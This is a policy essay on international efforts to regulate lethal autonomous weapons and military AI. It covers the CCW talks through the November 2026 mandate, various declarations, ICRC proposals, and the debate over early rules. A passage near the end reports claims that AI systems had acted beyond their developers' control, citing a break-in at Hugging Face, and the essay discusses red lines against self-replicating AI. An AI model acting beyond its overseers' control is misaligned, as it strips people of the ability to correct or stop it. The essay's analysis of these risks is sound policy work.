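In 2019 the GGE adopted 11 guiding principles. They affirm that humanitarian law applies to all weapon systems, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these systems because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also call for people and machines to interact in a way that keeps the use of these weapons lawful. But states adopted the principles without choosing among a treaty, a political declaration and a clarification of existing law. The principles don't prohibit any particular weapon, and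 states created no procedure for checking whether armies follow them.

Progress then stalled. In 2021, according to SIPRI, delegations led by India and Cuba objected to most of a draft report, so the group's Belgian chair had to issue it as a summary under his own name. The review conference that December therefore had little to build on. Israel, India, Russia and the United States opposed a ban, and the meeting ended without agreement on one.

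Two groups put forward competing texts in 2022. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that keeps an archive of the talks, lists a proposal for "principles and good practices" from Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States. It also lists a call for a legally binding instrument from twelve delegations, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines. A growing number of states favoured a "two-tiered" approach, which would prohibit weapons that no army could use lawfully and set limits and requirements for all others. This approach can work in a treaty or a non-binding text, so states could support it without agreeing on whether the rules should be binding.

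### The elements of September 2026

In 2023, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons three years to "consider and formulate" the elements of a possible instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding (United Nations, 2025). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, turned states' proposals into a "rolling text", a draft that delegations repeatedly read and amended. By September 2025, 39 parties and three observer states considered the May 2025 version a sufficient basis for completing the group's task.

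States argued at length over how to define the weapons. Some wanted to keep the word "lethal", which could leave weapons meant to damage equipment or injure people outside the rules. In September 2025, Austria warned that a poor definition, adopted only to reach consensus, could harm the talks "for decades or even centuries", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The American delegation answered that the group needed, and could achieve, both quality and consensus.

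The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records in an automatic transcript that is not an official record. The agreed elements cover five subjects:

- a description of what makes a weapon a lethal autonomous weapon system;
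- the application of humanitarian law, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- control and human judgement, and how people exercise them;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, including a requirement that its effects can be understood;
- responsibility and accountability.

The American delegate praised the paragraphs on human control and the description of the weapons, which the group had long been unable to agree on. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama's delegate regretted that ethical considerations and practical guidance on applying human judgement had been dropped. France's delegate listed other missing items, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to alter its own mission, testing standards, and ways to put accountability into practice.

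*Росія не зняла заперечень*, a November news report from Ukraine's РБК-Україна, reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft in September. They removed a central point of the debate, the requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. The final elements still require control and human judgement, but Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise these directly or indirectly. An army could probably argue that an officer who sets a drone's search area and target type in advance has met the remaining requirement, even if nobody looks at the target.

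The elements bind nobody. The GGE asked the Seventh Review Conference to endorse them and to decide by consensus how the work should continue.

### Rival mandates and the General Assembly vote

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, over three sessions, and wanted a draft protocol ready that year. Their plan named no specific prohibitions and would have built on the September elements, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

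Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, offered a slower version on 23 October, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end. The United States made its own proposal on 4 November. It wanted five more years of expert work leading to a non-binding instrument, according to *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter relaying Newsweek.

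The General Assembly has discussed autonomous weapons in parallel since 2022, when Austria and 69 other states made a joint statement. It passed resolutions in 2023 and 2024, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026. Diplomats kept these efforts modest because a small group of mostly Western states accepts only the CCW as a forum for these weapons. Austria and 20 other states, including Brazil, the Philippines, Switzerland and Venezuela, sponsored the October 2025 draft resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025).

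On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The vote showed how isolated the opponents were, but it did not legally bind the CCW. Because the text called only for "an instrument", governments could vote in favour without committing themselves to a binding treaty.

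Other counts of support are lower and measure different things. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the GGE's text, 66 of them CCW parties. During the November conference, the coalition counted more than 95 states that spoke in favour of a treaty.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Russia immediately objected to letting observers, including the European Union, take part in the debate. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, had reported the day before that diplomats expected this. Russia's objection blocked the agenda, so states held much of the week's discussion informally and in private.

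*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the following days. Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

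On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mainly have codified existing humanitarian law and developed further rules "where appropriate". HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, a repost of a report by the news agency AFP, describes the same draft. Few delegates seem to have known what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is itself a framework convention with five protocols attached.

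Supporters of a treaty made several concessions overnight. They agreed to replace the protocol with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to drop the presumption. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft called on states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions. The conference adopted the resulting text shortly before five.

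Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This matches Russia's public position in September, when its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, confirmed that some countries had rejected the word.

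The evidence about the United States is more mixed. It wanted a longer timetable and a non-binding result, and Løvold holds it jointly responsible for weakening the text. But diplomats said the American delegates looked for a path to consensus while Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Together, the reports suggest that Russia was responsible for the last-minute loss of "negotiate", and that both countries had helped weaken the text before then.

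### What the new mandate requires

The GGE must work through 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. It may also develop other measures. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, with a binding protocol among the options. This mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, which asked only for the elements of an instrument.

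The mandate does not commit states to prohibiting any weapon. A single objection could block the text or the recommendation on what form it should take, and the CCW parties would then have to adopt any protocol by consensus. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, describing the outcome as a "glass half full or half empty". She told reporters that the path to a binding instrument remained open. The procedural disputes also kept the parties from reviewing how well they were carrying out the convention's existing protocols, a routine task of the conference.

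Supporters of a treaty could try other routes. Panama suggested in September that states explore Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. Supporters could also negotiate through the General Assembly, or among willing states alone, as governments did with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Such a treaty might come sooner and contain stricter rules, but Russia and the United States would probably not join it.

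By the time of the decision, some of the weapons states were discussing were already in use. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that AI takes control of many drones in Ukraine for the last 500 metres of an attack. It also cites a UN report on Sudan, where drone strikes, some by semi-autonomous drones, caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of the year. Most of these weapons still involved a person at some stage. The Associated Press reports that drones that select and strike targets independently have been deployed in some instances but are not yet widespread.

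### Where five other powers stood

Press reports disagree about where governments stood if they were neither leading the campaign for a treaty nor openly blocking it. According to Antena 3, The Guardian listed Britain, France, Germany and South Korea among the states that resisted a binding law, and China among those willing to consider a new protocol. But Banner and Backbone notes that the American broadcaster NPR put France and Germany among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable for binding rules. The conference's decision cannot settle the question, because states adopted it by consensus, without a vote that would have recorded their positions. Official statements from before the conference partly settle it.

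France and Germany signed a joint paper with 42 other delegations for the CCW meeting of November 2025 (United Nations, 2025). Another working paper for that meeting describes the joint statement as support for the rolling text and for moving towards negotiations within the CCW (United Nations, 2025). In September 2026 France's delegate confirmed that the new mandate could be one for negotiations, but offered to accept a different mandate that could win consensus. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that France sought support during the conference for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, so France was not simply opposed to binding rules. Germany had also endorsed negotiations, but the joint paper does not show what legal form Germany preferred a year later.

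**Britain and South Korea** co-sponsored the voluntary principles with the United States in 2022 but did not sign the joint paper. In September 2026, Britain asked for a mandate with broad support, and South Korea stressed the need to keep all major states in the process. Neither requested treaty negotiations or ruled them out. Their record fits the Guardian's description fairly well.

**China** did not sign the joint paper either. Its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the CCW and hoped for a mandate acceptable to all. That statement is compatible with openness to a protocol but does not commit China to one.

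None of the five voted against the First Committee's resolution in October. This sets them apart from Russia and the United States on whether to start negotiations, but it does not show that they would accept a binding result.

### Declarations on military AI

Alongside the CCW talks, governments have discussed military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, such as software that suggests targets to human officers. The main forum is the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed its call to action. Israel attended but declined to endorse it, and the hosts did not invite Russia.

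At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments endorsed a Blueprint for Action, but China did not. The endorsers affirmed that military AI must comply with international law, but they committed only to further discussion of measures to make its use responsible. In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the summit's text. The United States and China both declined. Support for these non-binding texts fell while armies were using the technology more.

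The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy also dates from February 2023, and the US revised it that November. Its endorsers commit to reviewing whether new weapons are legal, training the people who use AI systems, testing the systems throughout their life cycles, and building in a way to switch them off if they behave unexpectedly. These commitments are more practical than most REAIM language, but each government decides for itself whether it has met them. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration, and only endorsers can take part in its meetings.

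General Assembly resolution 79/239, of 24 December 2024, put military AI as a whole on the UN's agenda. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored it, and Russia and North Korea voted against it. In it, states affirm that international law applies to military AI and ask the secretary-general to collect governments' views. A follow-up resolution in 2025 arranged informal exchanges among states. The process is open to every UN member, so it has a wider membership than the CCW, but the resolutions are non-binding recommendations.

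France launched the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems at the AI Action Summit it hosted in February 2025. The governments that endorsed it, most of them European, pledged not to let weapons that operate completely outside human control make life-and-death decisions. The pledge rules out an extreme case but leaves open how much human control is enough in an ordinary attack.

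### The United States and China

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently. The nuclear statement is the clearest commitment made in advance among these texts, since no state is known to have handed that decision to an AI system. It was also easy to make, because neither government had a programme to give up. The two leaders did not define human control or provide for any inspection.

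After a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The announcement provided for further exchanges but set no limits on military systems.

Trump and Xi met again during the week of the Geneva conference, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the American account, they discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. They made no commitment, and in Geneva the United States still held back from a binding treaty. The discussion may still be significant, because a rule that both leaders accepted would cover two of the armies with the most advanced AI.

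### The agreements compared

| Agreement | Whom it covers | What it obliges | Who checks | Technology at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGE's 11 principles, 2019 | All CCW parties | Nothing beyond existing law | Nobody | Defensive systems in long use; most others still predicted or demonstrated |
| REAIM texts, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | About 60, 61 and 35 endorsers | General principles and more dialogue | Nobody | AI targeting aids already in use by 2024 |
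| Political Declaration, 2023 | Over 50 endorsers | Political commitment to reviews, training and tests | Each government checks itself | AI targeting aids in early use |
| US-China nuclear statement, 2024 | United States and China | Political commitment to human control | Nobody | Prediction only |
| Resolution 79/239, 2024 | All UN members, as a recommendation | No duties on armies | Nobody; the secretary-general collects views | AI targeting aids in wartime use |
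| Paris declaration, 2025 | A mostly European group | Political commitment to human control | Nobody | First use of partly autonomous drones |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | United States and China | Talks and an incident channel | Nobody | General-purpose AI in wide use |
| GGE elements, September 2026 | All CCW parties | Nothing unless states turn them into an instrument | Nobody | Partly autonomous drones in several wars |
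| CCW mandate, November 2026 | All CCW parties | Two years of work and a recommendation on legal form | CCW parties receive the result | As above |

### Effects on state behaviour

Blanchard and Goussac concluded in September 2025 that nobody could yet assess the effect of the REAIM summits, the Political Declaration and the Paris declaration. They found that these initiatives had made policymakers more aware of military AI, but thought the texts were too general to change what governments regard as acceptable conduct. They made a partial exception for the work around the Political Declaration, which helps like-minded states build the capacity to manage military AI.

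They also confidentially interviewed diplomats from every UN regional group and found that governments considered more options in private than they mentioned in the debates. In public, the choice often appeared to be only whether to negotiate a treaty. The September 2026 elements, which came a year after their study, are more detailed than the declarations, but armies have had only a few months to respond to them.

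States do not have to report what they have changed because of the 2019 principles, so outsiders have no regular way to find out whether, for example, a defence ministry has cancelled a weapon or rewritten its rules for drone crews. In September 2026 India proposed that the GGE discuss how governments apply the principles and elements at home, and the United States proposed voluntary exchanges on state practice. Both proposals would produce some evidence, although neither would involve inspections and governments would choose what to disclose.

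## The case for rules before a capability is in use

The November mandate disappointed those who wanted binding limits on autonomous weapons before armies come to rely on them. They include the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), campaign groups such as Stop Killer Robots, and the seven states that had proposed negotiations for 2027. Four days before the conference opened, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. They argued that the expert group had already identified what a treaty should contain, and that without such a mandate the talks would stall while armies kept developing and deploying the weapons. Brazil's ambassador said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to the Los Angeles Times.

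### What the ICRC would ban and restrict

The ICRC first put its proposal to states in 2021, and its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets it out in full. The paper's argument starts from how the weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors compare what they detect with a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a type of military vehicle. When something matches, the weapon attacks. That person does not know exactly what it will hit, or where and when. To obey humanitarian law, a commander therefore has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and time it is active.

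The ICRC wants to ban weapons that make this judgement impossible because their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain what the weapons do. Weapons that use machine learning, and some swarms, would probably fall under this ban. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded gains legal protection at once, and a sensor may not detect the change. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine make life-and-death decisions.

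All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, within limits:

- **Targets:** Armies could use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. A house that enemy soldiers have occupied would not qualify.
- **Time and area:** Each operation would have a maximum duration and a boundary.
- **Scale:** The weapon could make only a limited number of attacks.
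- **Surroundings:** Armies could use the weapon only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- **Supervision:** A person would have to be able to monitor the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

The definition leaves out software that only steers a weapon, homes in on a target that a person has already chosen, or advises a human officer. Many of the drones in Ukraine that steer themselves for the last few hundred metres would fall outside the proposal. Kurir's *SVET STRAHUJE OD NOVOG ORUŽJA KOJE SAMO BIRA METE I UBIJA*, a Serbian retelling of a Guardian report, describes how an AI-guided Russian drone, probably aimed at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall in July 2026 and its fragments killed three civilians. The ICRC's proposed rules would have forbidden the attack if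 the drone selected the petrol station itself, but they would not have applied if an operator selected it and the software only guided the drone, though existing humanitarian law would.

How early these rules would come depends on the weapon. Warships' missile defences have been in use for decades, so limits on them would come late. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in August 2026, found no known case of a fully autonomous weapon attacking people. That can be true only of complex weapons, because the ICRC counts mines, which go off on contact or proximity without any further human decision, as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A ban on more advanced weapons that attack people might still come before they are used, unless activists are right that armies have already started using them.

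The limits on other weapons would at first have required little change from armies. In *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to the expert group, the ICRC described its proposals as in line with military practice at the time. Armies mostly used such weapons against objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. By 2026 the ICRC saw armies loosening these constraints. If this continues, rules that once matched normal practice will require armies to give up practices they have adopted.

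### How delay makes rules harder to agree

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 article on past attempts to limit weapons, Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states may find it easier to ban weapons their armed forces have not yet integrated into their arsenals, because they are not relying on those weapons for defence. The ICRC adds that every state can comply fully with a ban on a weapon nobody has fielded. No government has to destroy its stock first and hope that its rivals will follow. Fear that rivals would not follow has kept some military powers from giving up anti-personnel mines.

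Once armies buy a weapon, more people have reasons to defend it. Manufacturers have contracts to protect, and officers have written tactics and trained crews around it. An army that has replaced border guards with armed drones cannot accept a ban without recruiting new guards. In *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence*, Allen, a retired American general, expects agreement to be much easier before AI is "fully fielded and embedded in military planning". His argument covers military AI in general, including its use in nuclear command.

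Military practice can also influence how governments read the law. States already disagree about what humanitarian law requires of autonomous weapons. If many armies use them in cities and few governments object, lawyers can later cite that practice as evidence that the law allows such use. The ICRC fears that this would erode existing protections. Kurir reports that human rights groups similarly warn that delay could let companies and armies set the rules.

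The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, written for the 2026 conference, predicts that armed groups and criminal organisations will obtain these weapons. Cordula Droege, a senior ICRC official, warned that without regulation it would be much harder "to put the genie back in the bottle", according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. This argument for early rules is weaker for weapons that a group can assemble from commercial drones and published software, because a treaty among armies would not take either off the market. An early treaty would mainly slow the spread of designs that only a well-funded army could develop.

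Finally, states can repeal a ban that proves unnecessary, but they cannot undo deaths that occurred while they waited. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the director of Stop Killer Robots as saying after the November conference that delaying a binding treaty "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The argument assumes that the weapons would do more harm than the ones they replace. The ICRC says it has seen widespread devastation, rather than better outcomes for civilians, in recent wars between technologically advanced armies. But those wars involved many kinds of weapons and decisions by commanders, so they cannot show what autonomy contributed.

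Lamberth and Scharre's own history also shows a limit to the claim about arsenals. They find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, and that governments unsure of a new weapon's benefits may prefer to keep the option open. Some early bans may therefore have succeeded because few armies wanted the weapon. The United States and Russia expect autonomous weapons to be useful, so a ban would require them to give up an expected benefit even if they had none in service. Allen accepts that agreements must include China and Russia, since otherwise democracies would restrain only themselves.

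### Writing rules for a technology that will change

Supporters of early rules argue that lawmakers don't need to predict how a technology will develop, because they can write a rule around a weapon's purpose, its effects or the human control over it, and leave out the technical details. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban that relied on a technical detail with one based on purpose. The ban on poison gas before the First World War covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters was technically allowed. The later ban on blinding lasers covers lasers designed to blind, whatever their power.

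Two possible drafts of a ban on autonomous attacks on people show the difference. A technical draft might read: "No party may use a drone that identifies people with a camera and an onboard neural network and fires without a radio command." A draft based on control might read: "No party may use a weapon against people if, after activation, its sensors determine whom it attacks." Both cover a drone that recognises soldiers by camera and shoots them without asking an operator. The table shows how each draft applies when the drone's makers change its design.

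| Change in the weapon | Technical draft | Control draft |
|---|---|---|
| A heat sensor replaces the camera | No longer applies | Still applies |
| The recognition software moves to a computer on the ground | No longer applies | Still applies |
| The same equipment goes onto a wheeled robot | No longer applies | Still applies |
| An operator has two seconds to approve each attack | No longer applies | Unclear |

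The control draft still works after all three changes of equipment. But if an operator approves attacks too quickly to examine them, an army could still claim that a person made the decision, so the drafters would have to explain what counts as control. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input earlier in the process cannot replace control at the time of use. On this view, the operator must understand both the weapon and its surroundings, and the weapon may have to work slowly enough for a person to intervene.

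A 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI divides the means of control into three types. An army can limit the weapon itself, for example with a maximum operating time, control its surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out, and design how people supervise it. These measures make control concrete, but they bring back some of the technical detail that the drafters wanted to avoid. States could put the general prohibition in the treaty and the details in an annex that is easier to amend.

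Rules based on effects adjust more easily to new knowledge. If engineers learned to predict and explain the behaviour of a machine-learning weapon that is now too opaque, it would no longer fall under the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. The proposed ban on attacking people, however, would still apply even if machines became better than soldiers at recognising surrender. The ICRC accepts this because its objection is partly ethical, but someone who cares only about the number of casualties would see it as a flaw.

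The ICRC's two bans may also work better than its restrictions. Lamberth and Scharre find that armies at war have generally complied better with complete bans than with rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A rule against all autonomous attacks on people is fairly simple. Limits on area, duration and the presence of civilians require judgement in each operation, and an army under pressure may interpret them loosely.

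### Calls for red lines and for pacing AI development

The argument for early rules also applies to AI that companies build for civilian customers. Here, investors and business customers come to depend on a capability, and releasing a model's weights openly makes the capability's spread irreversible. Three public appeals from 2025 and 2026 call for action before certain capabilities exist or become common, but they differ in what they would prohibit and when.

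The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent signatories. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI to forbid everywhere, with strong means of enforcement. The call left the choice of red lines to governments, but its organisers suggested several, including bans on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons, deploying systems that can copy or improve themselves without human permission, and releasing cyber-attack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

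Some of these red lines would come earlier than others. The nuclear ban would come before the practice it prohibits, as the American and Chinese statement of 2024 did. A rule on cyber-attack agents would come later in the technology's development, since attackers already use AI to exploit software flaws. The suggested red lines mostly describe what a system does or what people use it for, so they should last longer than a rule tied to a technical quantity, such as the European Union's training threshold.

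The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would greatly outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would apply now and last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such a system safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Supporters of superintelligence would have to show that it is safe, rather than governments having to prove that it is harmful. It would be hard to decide when a company must stop, because ordinary improvements to a commercial model may also be steps towards superintelligence. Regulators would need a test to distinguish the two, and that test might become outdated.

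Pacing would slow AI development without prohibiting any particular capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first measure without waiting for its competitors. Slower development would give governments more time to learn what each model can do before the next one arrives, which would ease the information problem in the Collingridge dilemma. It could also protect the companies that already lead, including Anthropic.

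### Little urgency without victims

The main difficulty for all these proposals is that the earlier a rule is proposed, the less evidence its supporters have that it is needed. A capability nobody has used has no victims, so campaigners cannot show photographs of injuries or ask survivors to speak to diplomats, and governments that want the technology can dismiss the danger as speculation. In 1899 an American delegate refused to condemn gas shells partly because nobody had yet built any, so nobody could prove that they were unusually cruel.

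Campaigners often respond by linking the new weapon to one that people already condemn. During the campaign against blinding lasers, for example, the ICRC compared them with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. It compares autonomous weapons with landmines. Both attack when something sets off a sensor, and the person who put them there doesn't choose the victim. The comparison gives diplomats a familiar injury to consider and existing rules to borrow from, including those on time limits and self-destruction.

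The landmine comparison explains well why losing control over who is harmed matters, but it is incomplete. An advanced weapon may be able to tell a soldier from a child at least some of the time, which a mine cannot do. Mines also stay in the ground for years after a war, whereas most drones run out of power within hours. A government that believes its sensors are accurate can condemn mines and still reject a ban on autonomous weapons. The mine ban also has less political force now that several European countries have left the treaty because of threats from Russia.

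Another problem is that AI's harms often look like those of existing tools. The three people killed in Zaporizhzhia died from drone fragments, as many others have in attacks with human pilots. To show that AI caused their deaths, investigators would need to know what the software did and whether a pilot would have avoided the wall. A company also suffers much the same loss whether an AI agent or a human hacker steals its files. The public may see these events as more cases of a familiar problem, and governments can respond that existing laws cover them.

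For civilian AI, the analogy to existing weapons bans works best where the end result is a weapon that states already condemn. Biological weapons are already banned, and few governments would defend using a model to help make one. A red line for AI would still add something, because the existing ban covers the weapons and not how AI developers should test their models. Cyber-attacks carry less stigma. Many governments break into foreign computers themselves and may not want a rule that stigmatizes the practice.

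Warnings about losing control of AI have relied on comparisons with nuclear war and pandemics. These convey how much harm people fear but not how an AI system would cause it, so they give doubters little reason to change their minds. Real incidents may be more convincing. After the Geneva conference, the ICRC argued that states had no time to lose because AI systems were showing they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description and gave campaigners a real example in which nobody died, although it reveals little about how a weapon would behave in battle.

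## The case for waiting until harms are known

Supporters of early rules struggle to prove that a weapon is dangerous before anyone has used it, so their opponents argue that governments should wait. Most of these opponents still want armies to apply existing law to each new weapon and share good practice, but they would delay a binding treaty until experience shows that one is needed.

### Anderson and Waxman's alternative to a treaty

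The American law professors Anderson and Waxman give one of the fullest versions of the argument in their 2013 essay *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They expect weapons to become autonomous in small steps. One of their examples is an armed robot that infantry use to scout a town. An early version looks for enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to shoot. A later version starts the attack itself, and the operator can only veto it. A still later version fires without an operator's approval, unless it predicts civilian harm above a set level. No single step plainly turns a human-controlled weapon into a machine-controlled one, so they want lawyers to examine each design while engineers are still working on it.

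Supporters of waiting think existing law already supplies the tests for judging new weapons. An army may not use a weapon that it cannot aim at a specific target, or one that causes unnecessary suffering. Every attack must also follow the rules on protecting civilians. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check new weapons against the law before adopting them. The United States never joined that protocol but conducts its own reviews, and in the 1990s its lawyers rejected blinding lasers. None of these rules forbids a machine from choosing a target, and the same weapon could be lawful against submarines but unlawful in a crowded city.

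Anderson and Waxman want to postpone binding treaties, which they think would soon become obsolete or be too vague to matter. But they call the "wait-and-see view" shortsighted, because designs and expectations become fixed early, and they urge the United States to explain its standards publicly despite its habit of secrecy. One weakness of their plan is that few governments are known to review weapons systematically, and those that do seldom publish the results.

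### American and Russian reasons

American diplomats have taken a similar position for years. In September 2020 they told the expert group in Geneva that it needed a common understanding of what existing law requires (*Agenda item 5(a)*, 2020). A second US statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), added that the technology could help armies obey the law. In 2021 the United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The US five-year plan of November 2026 for non-binding guidelines continued the same policy.

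By March 2026 much of the dispute was about the phrase "human control". The American delegation rejected it and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary by two researchers that also covers the March 2025 session. At both sessions the Americans said that existing law does not require fixed standards of control. They argue that no single standard fits both a gun that shoots down incoming drones and a munition that circles over a city looking for targets. They also argue that fixed standards would handicap their forces against enemies without such standards, and that commanders remain accountable in any case.

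All sides accept that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) affirms that this law governs weapons "of the past, those of the present and those of the future". States disagree about whether existing law is enough. It forbids commanders to cause disproportionate civilian harm, but it sets no fixed limit on how long a weapon may search for targets by itself. The United States values that flexibility, while treaty supporters want to remove some of it.

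Russia also argues that existing law suffices, as Le Poidevin reported in March 2026. In papers for the expert group in 2017, it called the lack of working examples of autonomous weapons the main problem and argued that nobody could cleanly separate military from civilian work on autonomous systems. In 2019 it added that such weapons might make fewer errors than human operators. The lack of examples is now a much weaker objection because Russia deploys semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, as the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) notes. A rule about how armies use weapons would not restrict civilian robots, even though the technologies overlap.

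### Whether an early rule would miss its target

Anderson and Waxman predicted that governments would never agree on which weapons to prohibit, because the human role in operating them shrinks so gradually. In September 2026 the expert group did agree on a description of autonomous weapons, which makes the prediction look too pessimistic, although nobody has yet had to apply the wording to a disputed weapon. Gradual change is also an odd reason to wait, because if automation advances in small steps, it will be no easier in ten years to decide which weapons to prohibit, and armies will own more of the weapons that should be prohibited.

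Three years later, Anderson (2016) raised a related doubt in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, asking why diplomats were so eager to regulate weapons that were still hypothetical when cyber-weapons were already in use and spreading fast. Diplomats have limited time and can spend it on the wrong danger. But this objection is now dated. In November 2026, Brazil's delegate said that autonomous weapons no longer belonged to the future and that the rules were already late, according to РБК-Україна.

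The worry that early rules will regulate the wrong thing is most persuasive against rules that name a particular technique, and much less persuasive against limits on use, such as those the ICRC proposes.

### Whether a ban would cost civilian lives

Soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong people because they are frightened, exhausted or vengeful. A machine has no life to protect, so in principle it could hold its fire until it was surer of its target. Anderson and Waxman argue that a ban covering research would prevent anyone from finding out whether autonomous weapons save lives. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots* they call it "morally wrong" not to seek these gains. Anderson objects to a separate legal requirement of human control for the same reason. He argues that such a requirement, if it adds anything to existing law, could oblige an army to choose the more harmful of two weapons because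 a person operates it.

They also respond to the fear that safer wars would be easier to start. In their view, withholding protection from soldiers and civilians to restrain politicians would treat the people at risk as hostages.

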